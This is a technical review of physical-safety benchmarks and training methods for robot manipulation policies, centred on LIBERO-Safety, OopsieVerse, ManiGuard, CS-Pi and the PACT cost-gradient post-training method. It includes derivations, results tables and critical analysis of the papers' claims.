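LIBERO-Safety adds obstacles, moving objects and simulated human hands to the LIBERO tabletop tasks. A scene description lists the goal, the possible starting positions, the path of anything that moves by itself and the contacts the robot must avoid. The simulator varies the layout, lighting, textures, camera position and starting pose of the arm to produce 7,603 different scenes. Four suites concern physical safety: grasping objects by a suitable part, working beside a person, avoiding clutter on the table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object in mid-air. Each suite has three levels of five tasks. In the two avoidance suites, the obstacles stand still at the first level and move at the second. At the third, they are objects or hand poses that do not occur in the fine-tuning data.

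To make demonstrations, a person marks only a few gripper poses relative to the object, such as just before the grasp, at the grasp, and before and at the release. The software creates five variants of each pose and picks one per stage, so four stages give 5⁴ = 625 combinations. The planner, cuRobo, knows the exact shape and position of every obstacle. It connects the poses by a path x(t) that satisfies

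A(x(t)) ∩ O = ∅ at every time t,

where A is the space that the arm and any held object occupy, and O is the space that the obstacles occupy. Cui and colleagues generated 500 candidate paths for each of the 40 tasks in the first two levels, and human screening left 19,664. The recordings pair the planner's motions with camera images, from which the policy learns.

LIBERO-Safety ends a rollout at the first violation and counts it as a failure, so its "success rate" is what SafeVLA-Bench calls the safe success rate. Violations include contact between a protected object and the robot or anything it carries, and, in some tasks, too much gripper force. The collision rate is the share of rollouts that end in a collision. Because those rollouts stop there, the results cannot show how many would have become unsafe successes.

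### Three training conditions

Cui and colleagues compared fine-tuning on safe demonstrations with no fine-tuning and with fine-tuning on demonstrations recorded without obstacles. They ran this comparison on π0.5 and on OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that uses neither diffusion nor flow.

| Fine-tuning | π0.5: safe success | π0.5: collision | OpenVLA-OFT: safe success | OpenVLA-OFT: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
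| None | 0.7% | 75.7% | 0.0% | 80.3% |
| Obstacle-free demonstrations | 18.7% | 60.3% | 10.7% | 64.0% |
| Safe demonstrations, 500 per task | 51.3% | 10.0% | 42.7% | 11.7% |

The last row comes from the hardest level of hand avoidance. Cui and colleagues do not name the suite behind the other two rows, so the differences are approximate. They are unlikely to be an artefact of comparing different suites, because after safe fine-tuning π0.5 had a safe success rate of at least 35% at every level of every suite, well above the 18.7% in the second row.

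Results for the other policies varied widely, even though all were trained on the same demonstrations. The table gives safe success rates for five of the eight policies at the three levels of each avoidance suite.

| Policy | Action generation | Clutter: still / moving / unseen | Hands: still / moving / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Flow | 58.0 / 62.7 / 56.7% | 55.3 / 58.7 / 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Diffusion | 55.3 / 48.7 / 52.7% | 50.7 / 54.7 / 50.0% |
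| π0 | Flow | 0.7 / 10.7 / 0.7% | 3.3 / 4.7 / 0.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Neither | 65.3 / 41.3 / 40.0% | 61.3 / 50.7 / 42.7% |
| OpenVLA | Neither | 13.3 / 3.3 / 12.7% | 0.0 / 20.7 / 0.0% |

The type of action generation explains little of this, since π0 and π0.5 are both flow policies. Cui and colleagues credit π0.5's broader pretraining. But they trained both for 30,000 steps, with batches of 32 examples for π0 and 256 for π0.5, so π0 processed an eighth as many examples and may be undertrained.

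π0.5 avoided unseen obstacles almost as well as familiar ones, but its safe success rate in grasping fell from 78.7% with objects in their usual orientation to 35.3% with objects in unfamiliar ones.

### From 50 to 500 demonstrations

Ten times as many demonstrations made little difference to π0.5. On the unseen hands, going from 50 to 500 per task raised safe success from 48.9% to 51.3% and lowered collisions from 12.7% to 10.0%. With 150 rollouts per level (10 per task for each of three seeds), the drop in collisions amounts to about four rollouts, and the success rate varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. The change for π0.5 is therefore within the noise, although Cui and colleagues read the result as a joint improvement in skill and safety. The evidence is stronger for OpenVLA-OFT, whose collisions fell from 20.0% to 11.7%, or about two standard errors. Most of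 the benefit seems to come from the first 50 demonstrations per task.

The planner, which had exact obstacle positions, completed 87.0% of these tasks without a collision. The fine-tuned π0.5 did far worse, mostly for reasons other than collisions. With 500 demonstrations, about 39% of its rollouts failed without a collision. In the failures that Cui and colleagues examined, policies hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out, moved the arm into a posture it could not get out of, or grasped an object that looked similar to the target. A low collision rate therefore overstates how well the policy learned to get past obstacles.

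### Safe data or just more practice

Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations teaches a policy both the tasks and how to avoid hazards, so it is hard to tell how much the safety of the data matters. The obstacle-free condition helps only partly, because a policy trained without obstacles first encounters them in the test. A fairer comparison uses demonstrations of the same scenes that differ in how safe they are.

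Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, made such a comparison, though with small flow policies trained from scratch instead of a pretrained base policy. Their simulator gives each object a health of 100 and subtracts damage at every step. Mechanical damage is

Λ max(α F∥ + β F⊥ − E, 0),

where F∥ sums the parts of the contact forces along the object's acceleration, as in an impact, and F⊥ sums the rest, as in squeezing. The weights α and β, the threshold E and the scale Λ depend on the object. E is 15 for a wineglass and 80 for a laptop. Heat and spilled liquid can also cause damage.

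People recorded 60 or 90 demonstrations for each of five household tasks and could see the objects' health on screen during half of them. Balaji and colleagues then trained policies on different selections of the data. One selection dropped every episode in which any object's health fell below 95, and another dropped only the moments that led to damage within the next eight steps, the length of an action chunk. A policy trained on all the data to wipe a countertop always completed the task but did so safely only 35% of the time. Across the five tasks, filtering the data or showing demonstrators the damage substantially increased safe completions, with little loss of task success.

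The difference persisted on a real arm, where policies trained in simulation shelved a cereal box and poured water near a laptop. With filtered training data, the robot completed the task in 75% of 20 trials, did so safely in 65%, and behaved unsafely in 15%. With data from demonstrators who had no damage display, it completed the task in 70% of trials, did so safely in 5%, and behaved unsafely in 75%. The completion rates are close, so greater skill at the task cannot explain the gap in safety. The sample is small, and these policies received object positions directly instead of camera images.

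For pretrained VLAs, the closest evidence comes from *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned four diffusion and flow policies on 8,000 planner-made demonstrations, 40 for each of 200 simulated household tasks. Its limits forbid actions such as dropping or tipping objects, spilling liquid, or lifting a jar before closing it, but do not cap contact force. An automatic monitor discarded every demonstration that failed the task or broke a limit. The table covers the three policies that Peng and colleagues also tested before fine-tuning. A rollout counts as engaged once the robot touches a task object.

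| Policy | Engaged | Violation, if engaged | Violation, all rollouts | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, before | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| π0, after | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% | 27.0% |
| π0.5, before | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| π0.5, after | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA, after | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 7.5% |

Among rollouts in which the policy touched an object, fine-tuning lowered the violation rate for all three policies. But π0 and SmolVLA violated limits more often overall, because they touched objects in most rollouts after fine-tuning and had often touched nothing before it. Peng and colleagues did not fine-tune on unsafe or unfiltered demonstrations of the same tasks, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from filtering.

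LIBERO-Safety varied the number of demonstrations for π0.5, and the effect depended on the task. For picking an object out of clutter, safe success rose from 63.6% with 8 demonstrations per task to 80.0% with 40. No policy broke a limit on these tasks in simulation, so only skill could improve. For putting an object into a drawer, safe success never exceeded 3.8%, and the violation rate among engaged rollouts varied between 30% and 42% without a clear trend.

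### Why violations remain

The demonstrations cover only states that a competent planner would visit. A policy's small errors carry the arm into states that the data do not cover. If each action chunk has a 0.5% chance of taking the arm into such a state, the chance that this happens at least once in 40 chunks is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. If the gripper drifts to within a centimetre of a bottle, no demonstration shows how to back away. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no unsafe motions, and Peng and colleagues suggest adding near-failures and recoveries.

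The timing of violations in *ManiGuard* fits this account. When unstacking objects, the base π0.5 typically broke a limit as soon as it touched something. After fine-tuning, the policy had learned to begin safely but still broke limits later, with the median first violation coming about a third of the way from first contact to the end of the episode.

Safe demonstrations also contain no information about how near a limit is. A path that clears a bottle by a millimetre and one that clears it by ten centimetres both satisfy the planner's condition A ∩ O = ∅, so both become equally good examples. A policy that copies the first path with an error of half a centimetre may well hit the bottle. Enlarging the obstacles during planning would leave more room for error but would also rule out narrow spaces that the arm can enter. Contact force allows no equally simple margin because it depends on more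 than the path.

Balaji and colleagues also used their damage measure as a penalty in reinforcement learning, where it provides a graded signal. They started with the flow policy for shelving a cereal box that had learned from demonstrators without a damage display. They froze its weights and trained a small network to choose its starting noise. The reward was 1 for a completed task, minus a multiple of the damage. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%, while overall task completion stayed about the same. About two-thirds of rollouts were still unsafe or unfinished, perhaps because choosing the noise can only select among motions that the frozen policy already generates.

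### Human effort and narrow routes

Planners greatly reduce human work. Cui and colleagues report 1.8 minutes of it per task with their method, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand, and one set of marked poses yields hundreds of demonstrations. But people still had to screen 20,000 candidate paths, which would take about 28 hours at five seconds each. Peng and colleagues needed 1,547 hand-annotated grasps for 221 objects, plus a motion template for each of six kinds of task. A planner also needs a scene with known geometry, which usually means a simulator. The policy itself can supply the demonstrations if a cost gradient steers its rollouts away from hazards. The PACT experiments include this approach as a baseline.

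The policy might also learn to copy the demonstrated routes instead of learning to avoid obstacles. Cui and colleagues tested this by removing the obstacles from the table. The fine-tuned π0.5 then moved straight to its target rather than repeating the detours in its training data, but they show only an example path and do not report how often this happened. Moving objects to new places raised the policy's collision rate on table clutter only from 2.7% to 6.3%.

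The policies in *ManiGuard* were much more brittle. When Peng and colleagues moved the jar and its goal together to another part of the table, π0.5's safe success on the jar tasks fell from 27% to zero, and violations among engaged rollouts rose from 39% to 67%. The training data may explain the difference. LIBERO-Safety randomises the layout across its demonstrations, whereas *ManiGuard* keeps each task's layout fixed and varies mainly the grasp and the planned path.

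This brittleness may not show up in simulation. On a real arm, the fine-tuned π0.5 violated no safety limits in 30 attempts at a clutter task in the familiar layout. When the target's appearance or the objects' positions changed, it violated a limit in 17 of 30 attempts, while the matching simulation recorded no violations.

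## PACT: how the gradient of a safety cost becomes a training target

A differentiable safety cost provides information that safe demonstrations lack. Its value measures how near the limit is, and its gradient points in the direction in which the cost rises fastest. PACT (Wu et al., ICML 2026) uses this gradient to train a diffusion or flow policy on the policy's own rollouts. It needs no demonstrations, task reward or labels marking rollouts as good or bad.

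### The closest policy within the limits

PACT looks for the policy closest to the base policy μ among those within budget:

minimise E[D_KL(π ‖ μ)] subject to E[c_k(s, a)] ≤ d_k for every k.

Giving each limit a multiplier λ_k ≥ 0 turns this into a single objective:

minimise E[D_KL(π ‖ μ) + Σ_k λ_k (c_k(s, a) − d_k)].

Now fix the multipliers and solve for one state at a time. The problem has the same form as the trade-off behind preference training, with −Σ_k λ_k c_k as the reward and β = 1, so the solution has the same form too:

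π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(−Σ_k λ_k c_k(s, a)) / Z(s).

This is the *tilted distribution*, the base policy's probabilities scaled down where the cost is high. The cost function scores any single action directly, whereas preference training has to infer from pairs of rollouts which actions are better.

### Three costs for the same error

How much the tilt helps depends heavily on the shape of the cost. Suppose a gripper must grasp a part next to a fragile component. Under the base policy, the gripper's sideways error e is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 mm. The gripper hits the component if e is above +3 mm, which is unsafe, and misses the part if e is below −3 mm. Each happens in 6.7% of attempts.

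The simplest cost is the error itself, with λ = 0.5 per millimetre. The base density is proportional to exp(−e²/8), and the tilt multiplies it by exp(−e/2). The exponents sum to −(e + 2)²/8 plus a constant, so the result is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of −2 mm. In general, a linear cost shifts a normal distribution by λ times its variance. The table compares this cost with one that applies only beyond the limit and one that grows with the square of the error.

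| Cost | Mean error | Unsafe | Missed | Safe success | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 mm | 6.7% | 6.7% | 86.6% | 0 |
| Linear, 0.5 per mm | −2.0 mm | 0.6% | 30.9% | 68.5% | 0.50 |
| Only beyond +3 mm, 2 per mm | −0.2 mm | 2.4% | 7.0% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Squared error, 0.125 per mm² | 0 mm | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 0.10 |

The linear cost makes collisions about eleven times rarer, but the gripper misses the part more than four times as often. The cost keeps pushing the gripper away from the component even where there is plenty of room. Staying close to the base policy does not prevent this, because the KL divergence does not depend on whether a change in behaviour matters for the task. The post-trained policy has a KL divergence of 0.5, lower than the 0.69 of a policy that drops half of its behaviour.

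A cost that starts at the limit leaves the relative odds of all safe actions unchanged. It removes fewer collisions but adds almost no misses. The squared cost does best because it pulls the gripper towards the centre from both sides. Whoever writes this cost has to know where the gripper should be, so it contains information about the task as well as the danger.

### PACT's safety costs

The costs in PACT are of this last kind. Wu and colleagues adapted them from *SafeBimanual* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a method that corrects the motions of two-armed robots at run time. Deng and colleagues examined 1,320 demonstrations of 65 two-armed tasks and found that five patterns covered over 96% of the unsafe interactions: colliding objects, misaligned objects, grippers that poke an object, grippers that pull an object apart, and colliding grippers. PACT has costs for poking and misalignment,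 and a third for gripper rotation, which is not among the five.

- **Poking:** ‖(I − dd^T)(k − p)‖², where p is the position of the gripper, d the direction in which it approaches, and k the point it should grasp. This is the squared distance by which the gripper would pass k if it kept going straight.
- **Alignment:** ‖(I − zz^T)l‖² + w(z^T l − h)². In pouring, l runs from the cup to the mouth of the bottle, z is the axis of the cup and h is the right height. The first term grows when the bottle is off to one side, and the second when it is too high or too low, with w as the relative weight.
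- **Rotation:** 1 − max_i u^T z_i, where u is the gripper's upward direction and the z_i are the directions that the object allows. It is zero when the gripper lines up with any one of them.

The gradient of each cost with respect to the joint angles is easy to compute because gripper position is a smooth function of the joint angles, and Deng and colleagues assume that a held object moves rigidly with the gripper during an action chunk. None of the costs includes force. Wu and colleagues leave force-sensitive contact to future work, and their method would need a differentiable model of contact to handle it.

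A bottle centred over the cup is safer and more likely to fill it. This overlap may explain why PACT improved both safety and task success in its experiments. A cost that only measures danger, such as distance from a bystander object, might not improve task success.

### From a density to a noise target

As in preference training, Z(s) is impractical to compute, but a diffusion policy needs only the score. For clean actions, taking the logarithm and the gradient gives

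∇ log π*(a|s) = ∇ log μ(a|s) − Σ_k λ_k ∇c_k(s, a),

and Z(s) has disappeared because it does not depend on a.

The sampler works with noisy actions, though, and the cost of a noisy action means little. What matters is the cost of the clean action that it will become. Adding noise to both distributions gives

π*_t(a_t|s) = μ_t(a_t|s) · E[exp(−Σ_k λ_k c_k(s, a)) | a_t] / Z(s).

The average runs over the clean actions a that could have produced a_t, weighted by how likely each is under the base policy. Writing this average as exp(−C_t(s, a_t)) gives the score at every noise level:

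∇ log π*_t = ∇ log μ_t − ∇C_t.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved this relation for general cost functions in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and PACT applies it to safety. Wu and colleagues define a separate noisy cost for each limit and add these costs. With several limits, the sum is only approximate because the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Using a single C_t for the weighted sum avoids this problem.

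The last step is to turn the score into a noise prediction. The predicted noise is −σ_t times the score, so multiplying the relation by −σ_t gives the target:

ε*(a_t, s, t) = ε_φ(a_t, s, t) + σ_t ∇C_t(s, a_t).

When little noise remains, C_t is close to the weighted cost itself, and the target becomes

ε* = ε_φ + σ_t Σ_k λ_k ∇c_k.

The cost gradient has a plus sign in the target noise because the sampler subtracts the predicted noise. The sampler's estimate of the clean action, (a_t − σ_t ε*)/α_t, therefore equals the base policy's estimate minus (σ_t²/α_t) Σ_k λ_k ∇c_k, which shifts it down the cost gradient.

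The formula in the paper is not suitable for implementation as printed. Wu and colleagues print a minus sign and divide the gradient by σ_t, while their version for practical use omits σ_t. With the usual meaning of ε, the minus sign would steer the robot towards danger. Training reduced violations, so their code presumably uses a consistent sign. Omitting σ_t has the same effect as using a multiplier of λ/σ_t, which grows as the noise shrinks, so a value of λ that works with one version of the formula will not work with another.

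For a flow policy with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t, the same calculation gives a target for the velocity:

v* = v_φ + (t/(1 − t)) Σ_k λ_k ∇c_k.

The sampler subtracts the velocity at each step, so this also moves the action towards lower cost.

### Estimating the clean action

Computing C_t exactly would mean averaging over every clean action that could lie behind a_t. Lu and colleagues train a second network to predict it, by comparing the costs of many samples at once. PACT takes a shortcut that needs no extra network. It computes the policy's estimate of the clean action,

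â = (a_t − σ_t ε_φ(a_t, s, t))/α_t,

and uses the cost of that one action:

∇C_t ≈ Σ_k λ_k ∇_{a_t} c_k(s, â).

The gradient has to pass back through the policy network because â depends on a_t partly through the network's noise prediction. The shortcut is exact for a normal distribution and a linear cost, as in the second row of the table, but not in general. This is because â is the mean of the clean actions that could have produced a_t, and the cost at that mean can be very different from the average cost of those actions.

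Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, a method for sampling safe actions from flow policies, make this the centre of their case against cost gradients. In one dimension, the error is approximately

E[c(a)] − c(â) ≈ ½ c''(â) Var(a | a_t),

half the curvature of the cost times the variance of the possible clean actions. A sharp cost has a large curvature near the limit, and a hard limit is the extreme case. The variance is large early in denoising, when the policy has not settled on an action. If it might still pass an obstacle on either side, the mean can go straight through the obstacle, and the gradient there need not point towards either safe route.

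Bhattacharya and colleagues found two sets of joint angles for a seven-joint robot arm that put the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same place. Averaging the two sets puts it 31 cm away. In simulation, they tested a policy on reaching a target with the gripper pointing down. Without guidance, the arm reached the target position in 98.9% of attempts, but the gripper was rarely pointing down. With guidance, the arm met both requirements in at most 6.7% of attempts, and at the guidance strength that achieved this, it reached the position in only 7.8%.

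CS-Pi, Bhattacharya and colleagues' own method, evaluates costs only on fully denoised actions. It draws a complete action chunk, moves it to the nearest safe one, adds noise and lets the policy denoise the result. It adds more noise when the chunk had to move farther, and it repeats the loop until the policy itself produces a safe chunk. For a preference such as gripper orientation, CS-Pi replaces the move to the nearest safe chunk with a step that balances lowering the cost against keeping the change small. On the test above, CS-Pi raised the share of attempts that met both requirements to 65.6%, and the arm still reached the position in 98.9%. In a shelf task with obstacles absent from the demonstrations, it completed the task safely in 81.3% of attempts, compared with 32.0% for gradient guidance. However, CS-Pi needs the obstacle positions whenever the robot runs, a requirement that PACT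 is designed to avoid.

### Why only the last steps

PACT addresses the averaging problem by using the cost gradient only when almost no noise remains, at t below t_c = 0.03. In the original Diffusion Policy, which takes 100 denoising steps, this covers the last three. At higher noise levels, the target is the pre-update policy's prediction, with no safety term. Restricting the gradient this way reduces the error and saves many backward passes through the network.

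With the flow schedule, the variance of the possible clean actions at t = 0.03 is at most about 0.001 for a broad, smooth distribution, in the network's scaled units. At t = 0.5 it can be close to 1. PACT also creates its noisy training actions by adding noise to actions the policy has chosen. At t = 0.03 these almost never land halfway between two routes, so the obstacle example hardly applies. Low noise weakens the objection about sharp costs less, because a yes-or-no cost has a gradient of zero on both sides of the limit at any noise level. PACT's own costs are smooth, which suits the shortcut much better.

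The results from *CS-Pi* do not settle whether late gradients can correct a motion, because its gradient guidance acts at every denoising step. In a more direct test, Deng and colleagues add the cost gradient at run time in only the last three steps. Across three policies and eight simulated tasks, this reduced the share of rollouts with an unsafe interaction from 43.9% to 25.0%. Late gradients can therefore correct many motions, at least with costs of this type.

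But the restriction keeps PACT from changing how often the policy takes each route around an obstacle, which the closed-form solution does not show. Suppose the base policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the weighted cost of the left route is 2 higher. The tilted distribution would go left only 12% of the time. The route is already settled by t = 0.03, though, so a student that perfectly matched PACT's practical targets would still go left half the time and would only adjust its path within each route. If one unit of the network's scale is 10 cm, the noise left at t = 0.03 is about 3 mm, which gives a rough idea of how large the adjustments can be without a very large multiplier. This is enough to correct a gripper that is a few millimetres off, but it does little for a policy that goes to the wrong side of an obstacle.

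In the experiments, π0.5 denoises in five steps. If the steps are equal in size, its network runs at t = 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, where the printed target contains no safety term. Its measured gains must then come either from training near t = 0, which could affect the other noise levels because they share weights, or from an implementation that differs from the printed algorithm.

### Training on the policy's own rollouts

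The noise target defines a safer policy, which Wu and colleagues call the *implicit safety teacher*. A robot could use this policy by computing the cost gradient during execution, as *SafeBimanual* does, but the costs depend on privileged state, such as grasp-point positions and object axes.

PACT therefore trains a student, initially a copy of the base policy, to reproduce the teacher's predictions from ordinary observations. The loss is the average of

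‖ε_θ(a_t, s, t) − ε*(a_t, s, t)‖²

over the student's own states and actions. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. The current policy performs a batch of rollouts, and the system records the states and actions, including the privileged state.
2. A frozen copy of the current policy becomes the old policy.
3. For each training example, the system adds noise to a recorded action and uses the old policy to estimate the clean action.
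4. If t is below 0.03, it computes the cost gradient at that estimate and adds it to the old policy's noise prediction. Otherwise the old prediction is the target.
5. Gradient descent moves the student towards the targets, usually over many passes through the batch.
6. The system discards the batch, and the next iteration starts with new rollouts.

PACT gets a correction for every action chunk in a single rollout that goes wrong, whereas preference training needs a safe and an unsafe rollout from the same starting state. Because the data come from the student, training covers the states that its own mistakes lead to, which planner-made demonstrations leave out.

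Wu and colleagues obtain the privileged state on a real robot by adding an external depth camera and vision models that find grasp points and estimate object poses. GPT-4o selects which costs apply at each stage based on the scene. The added camera and models are used only while the robot collects training data.

However, the student cannot learn everything from the teacher, because squared error makes it learn the average target across all states that look the same to its cameras. If an object hidden from the cameras could be to the left or right of the gripper, the corrections for the two cases may cancel out.

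Averaging also makes PACT less sensitive to noise. Wu and colleagues found that it tolerated random errors of up to about 2 cm in the privileged state. The gradient of a squared cost changes linearly with the position of the grasp point, so random errors with a mean of zero leave the average target unchanged. But if a miscalibrated camera reports every object 2 cm too far to the left, the errors do not average out, and training will pull the robot towards the wrong place.

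### Tightening the limits gradually

Applying the full multipliers at once can ruin the policy. A half-trained student may drift into unfamiliar states, and its next batch of rollouts then comes from those states, which makes the drift worse. Wu and colleagues saw success fall to nearly zero when this happened.

They therefore increase the multipliers in small steps, following a schedule η_i that rises from 0 to 1. With N iterations they use η_i = i/N. Each iteration starts from the previous policy and adds only the increment Δη = η_i − η_{i−1}:

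ε_i = ε_old + σ_t Δη Σ_k λ_k ∇c_k.

In the ideal case, each step multiplies the density by exp(−Δη Σ_k λ_k c_k). The increments Δη add up to 1, so the steps together give exactly the same tilted distribution as before.

In the gripper example, dividing the linear cost into four equal steps moves the mean by 0.5 mm at a time. Each step has a KL divergence of 0.031 from the policy before it, compared with 0.5 for the single jump. Over the four steps, unsafe attempts fall from 6.7% to 4.0%, 2.3%, 1.2% and finally 0.6%, while misses rise from 6.7% to 10.6%, 15.9%, 22.7% and 30.9%. The schedule makes each policy a better starting point for training the next, but it does not correct a badly chosen cost. An engineer who tracked misses could stop after the first step, but the algorithm does not measure them.

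A theorem in *PACT* states that each step keeps the policy shift within a bound and never increases the cost. The argument is short. Let ℓ be the weighted cost Σ_k λ_k (c_k − d_k). Each step looks for the policy that minimises

D_KL(π ‖ π_old) + Δη E[ℓ].

The old policy is itself a candidate, with a divergence of zero, so the best policy can do no worse:

D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old) + Δη E_new[ℓ] ≤ Δη E_old[ℓ].

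The divergence is never negative, so the new average cost cannot exceed the old one. Rearranging the inequality shows that the divergence is at most Δη times the fall in average cost. That fall can't be larger than the whole range of ℓ, which gives the bound in the theorem:

D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old) ≤ Δη (ℓ_max − ℓ_min).

For one step of the gripper example, ℓ falls by 0.25, so the divergence is at most 0.0625. The true value is half of that. The theorem's bound is far looser, and it applies only if the errors have a cut-off, because a normally distributed error has no maximum. With a cut-off at ±6 mm, ℓ has a range of 6 and the bound is 1.5, almost fifty times the true value.

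The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum at every step, which a finite network trained on a finite batch with approximate gradients does not do. More importantly, the proof averages both costs over the states that the *old* policy visited. It shows that the new policy would choose lower-cost actions in those states, but not that whole rollouts of the new policy have a lower cost, because different actions lead to different states. Small steps limit this problem, but the shift adds up over a rollout. If the divergence is 0.031 for each action chunk, it reaches 1.25 over a rollout of 40 chunks, which is enough to change where the robot ends up. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether violations fall from one iteration to the next.

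### What fixed multipliers leave out

PACT starts with a budget d_k for each limit, but the budgets don't affect training. Because each multiplier λ_k is fixed, the term −λ_k d_k is constant and vanishes from the gradient. Wu and colleagues choose the multipliers by trying several values. The result may satisfy a given budget, but the algorithm doesn't check whether it does.

In the gripper example, a cost of 2 per millimetre beyond +3 mm leaves 2.4% of attempts unsafe when the base policy has a standard deviation of 2 mm. With a standard deviation of 3 mm, the same multiplier λ leaves 3.9% unsafe, which would exceed a budget of 3%. To enforce that budget, training would have to measure violations and adjust λ, as constrained reinforcement learning does.

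The tilt also depends only on the cost of the current action chunk. In the real-world experiments, a chunk is 24 commands at 30 per second, so the costs cover at most the next 0.8 seconds. Gripping a bottle near the top may incur no safety cost at that moment but make the bottle slip several seconds later, during pouring. The original objective covers such effects in principle, because it averages costs over the states that the new policy will visit, but solving it one state at a time removes them. Lu and colleagues, who apply the same mathematics to reinforcement learning, instead tilt the base policy by the expected sum of future rewards. Doing the equivalent for safety would require a second network to predict future costs. PACT has no such network, which makes training simpler and more stable, but whoever designs the costs must express delayed dangers as something detectable in the current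 motion.

Finally, no finite multiplier removes unsafe actions completely. The factor exp(−λc) is never zero, so any action that the base policy might take remains possible. Raising the multiplier in the gripper example from 2 to 10 per millimetre reduces unsafe attempts from 2.4% to 0.6%, and doubling it to 20 only halves that rate. The remaining violations do become milder, with their average depth beyond the limit falling from 0.34 mm at a multiplier of 2 to 0.09 mm at 10. That may be good enough for a soft object, but under a per-step limit on force or clearance, every one of them is a failure. Wu and colleagues describe PACT as a way to reduce risk, not as a formal safety guarantee.

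## PACT: results in simulation and on real robots

Wu and colleagues tested how much risk PACT removes on seven tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots, and on four tasks with real arms. The simulated tasks are picking up two soda bottles, picking up two bottles of varied shape, handing over an apple, handing over a block, putting two shoes in a box, pouring water and stacking two blocks. The simulator varies the lighting and textures and adds irrelevant objects to the table.

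The base policies were Diffusion Policy, DP3, RDT-1B and π0.5. Each learned from 200 expert demonstrations per task, and the two larger ones also learned from RoboTwin's public demonstrations. Post-training used only the policies' own rollouts in 1,000 further scenes. The poking cost applied to every task. The alignment cost applied to the block handover, pouring and stacking, and the rotation cost applied to the shoes and stacking.

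For the safe rate, a rollout counts as unsafe if a gripper finger pokes an object (touches it anywhere other than the intended grasp), if an object falls freely by more than 5 cm, or if an object that the robot is not holding tips by more than 60°. Because the safe rate does not measure the training costs directly, it is a fairer test than grading a policy on those costs, although both include poking.

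| Base policy | Success, before | Success, after | Safe, before | Safe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
| DP3 | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π0.5 | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Safety and success rates rose for every policy on every task, and the mean gains in the table are 21 percentage points for safety and 23 for success. The abstract gives larger averages, a 31.0% reduction in violations and a 30.7% improvement in task success. Wu and colleagues write on their project page that these averages cover simulated and real manipulation, but they do not show how they calculated them. Weighting the simulated and real averages equally gives gains of about 29 and 30 points, so the abstract's figures probably combine the two in a similar way.

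These results don't include the safe success rate, but the other two rates put bounds on it. On any task, it can't exceed the lower of the two and must be at least their sum minus 100%. Averaged over the seven tasks, π0.5's safe success rate was therefore at most 32% before PACT and at least 43% after. RDT-1B went from at most 32% to at least 41%, and Diffusion Policy from at most 29% to at least 41%. For DP3 the bounds overlap, so its safe success rate may not have improved.

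DP3 was also the weakest policy initially. Its success rate at picking up the varied bottles rose from 4% to 11% with post-training. Wu and colleagues attribute its smaller gains to missing skills, which a policy cannot learn from corrections to nearly right motions.

### Why safety and success rose together

In most of these tasks, the unsafe contact also makes the robot fail. A finger that pokes a bottle tends to knock it over, and the task of picking up two bottles counts as a success only if both stay upright. On that task, PACT raised Diffusion Policy's safe rate from 36% to 89% and its success rate from 67% to 96%.

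In pouring, the alignment cost is even more closely tied to the success criterion. The simulator counts a pour as successful when the bottle is tilted by at least 60° with its mouth above the cup, and the cost pulls the mouth toward that position. Success at pouring rose by 25 to 48 percentage points depending on the policy, the largest average gain of the seven tasks.

Success and safety rates differed widely in block stacking. After PACT, π0.5 completed the stack in 92% of rollouts but was safe in only 30%, so in at least 62% of rollouts it broke a safety limit while building the stack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to very tight safety margins. With the shoes, the original Diffusion Policy was safe more often than it succeeded (66% of attempts versus 23%), because many of its failures broke no safety limit.

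### Comparison with other training methods

Wu and colleagues compared PACT with other methods on four of the tasks, always starting from the same Diffusion Policy. The table averages their results over those tasks.

| Method | Training data | Success | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | None | 58% | 36% |
| PPO | Own rollouts, renewed | 68% | 42% |
| DIPO | Own rollouts, renewed | 69% | 44% |
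| Imitation of corrected rollouts | Corrected rollouts, renewed | 72% | 49% |
| Imitation of guided rollouts | 1,000 guided rollouts | 73% | 63% |
| Offline distillation | 1,000 own rollouts | 72% | 43% |
| Offline distillation | 1,000 guided rollouts | 73% | 46% |
| JM2D | None (acts at run time) | 76% | 50% |
| PACT | Own rollouts, renewed | 86% | 71% |

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a common reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely if it did better than average. DIPO instead moves each recorded action slightly down the cost gradient and trains the policy on the result. In these experiments, both methods were trained only on the safety cost, with no reward for completing the task. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how PACT would perform against reinforcement learning with a good task reward. Wu and colleagues also report that PACT converged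 more than five times faster than the reinforcement learning methods.

DIPO used the same cost gradient as PACT, with the same weight, but reached a safe rate of only 44%, so access to the gradient can't fully explain PACT's lead. One likely reason for the lead is that PACT's training target leaves the old policy's prediction unchanged at most noise levels. This preserves the rest of the policy's behaviour, whereas DIPO has to relearn the whole distribution from shifted samples.

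In imitation of corrected rollouts, the base policy controls the first part of the task, and the implicit safety teacher, which is the base policy with the cost gradient added, controls the rest. The policy is then trained to imitate these rollouts. This raised success nearly as much as any baseline did, but about half of all rollouts were still unsafe.

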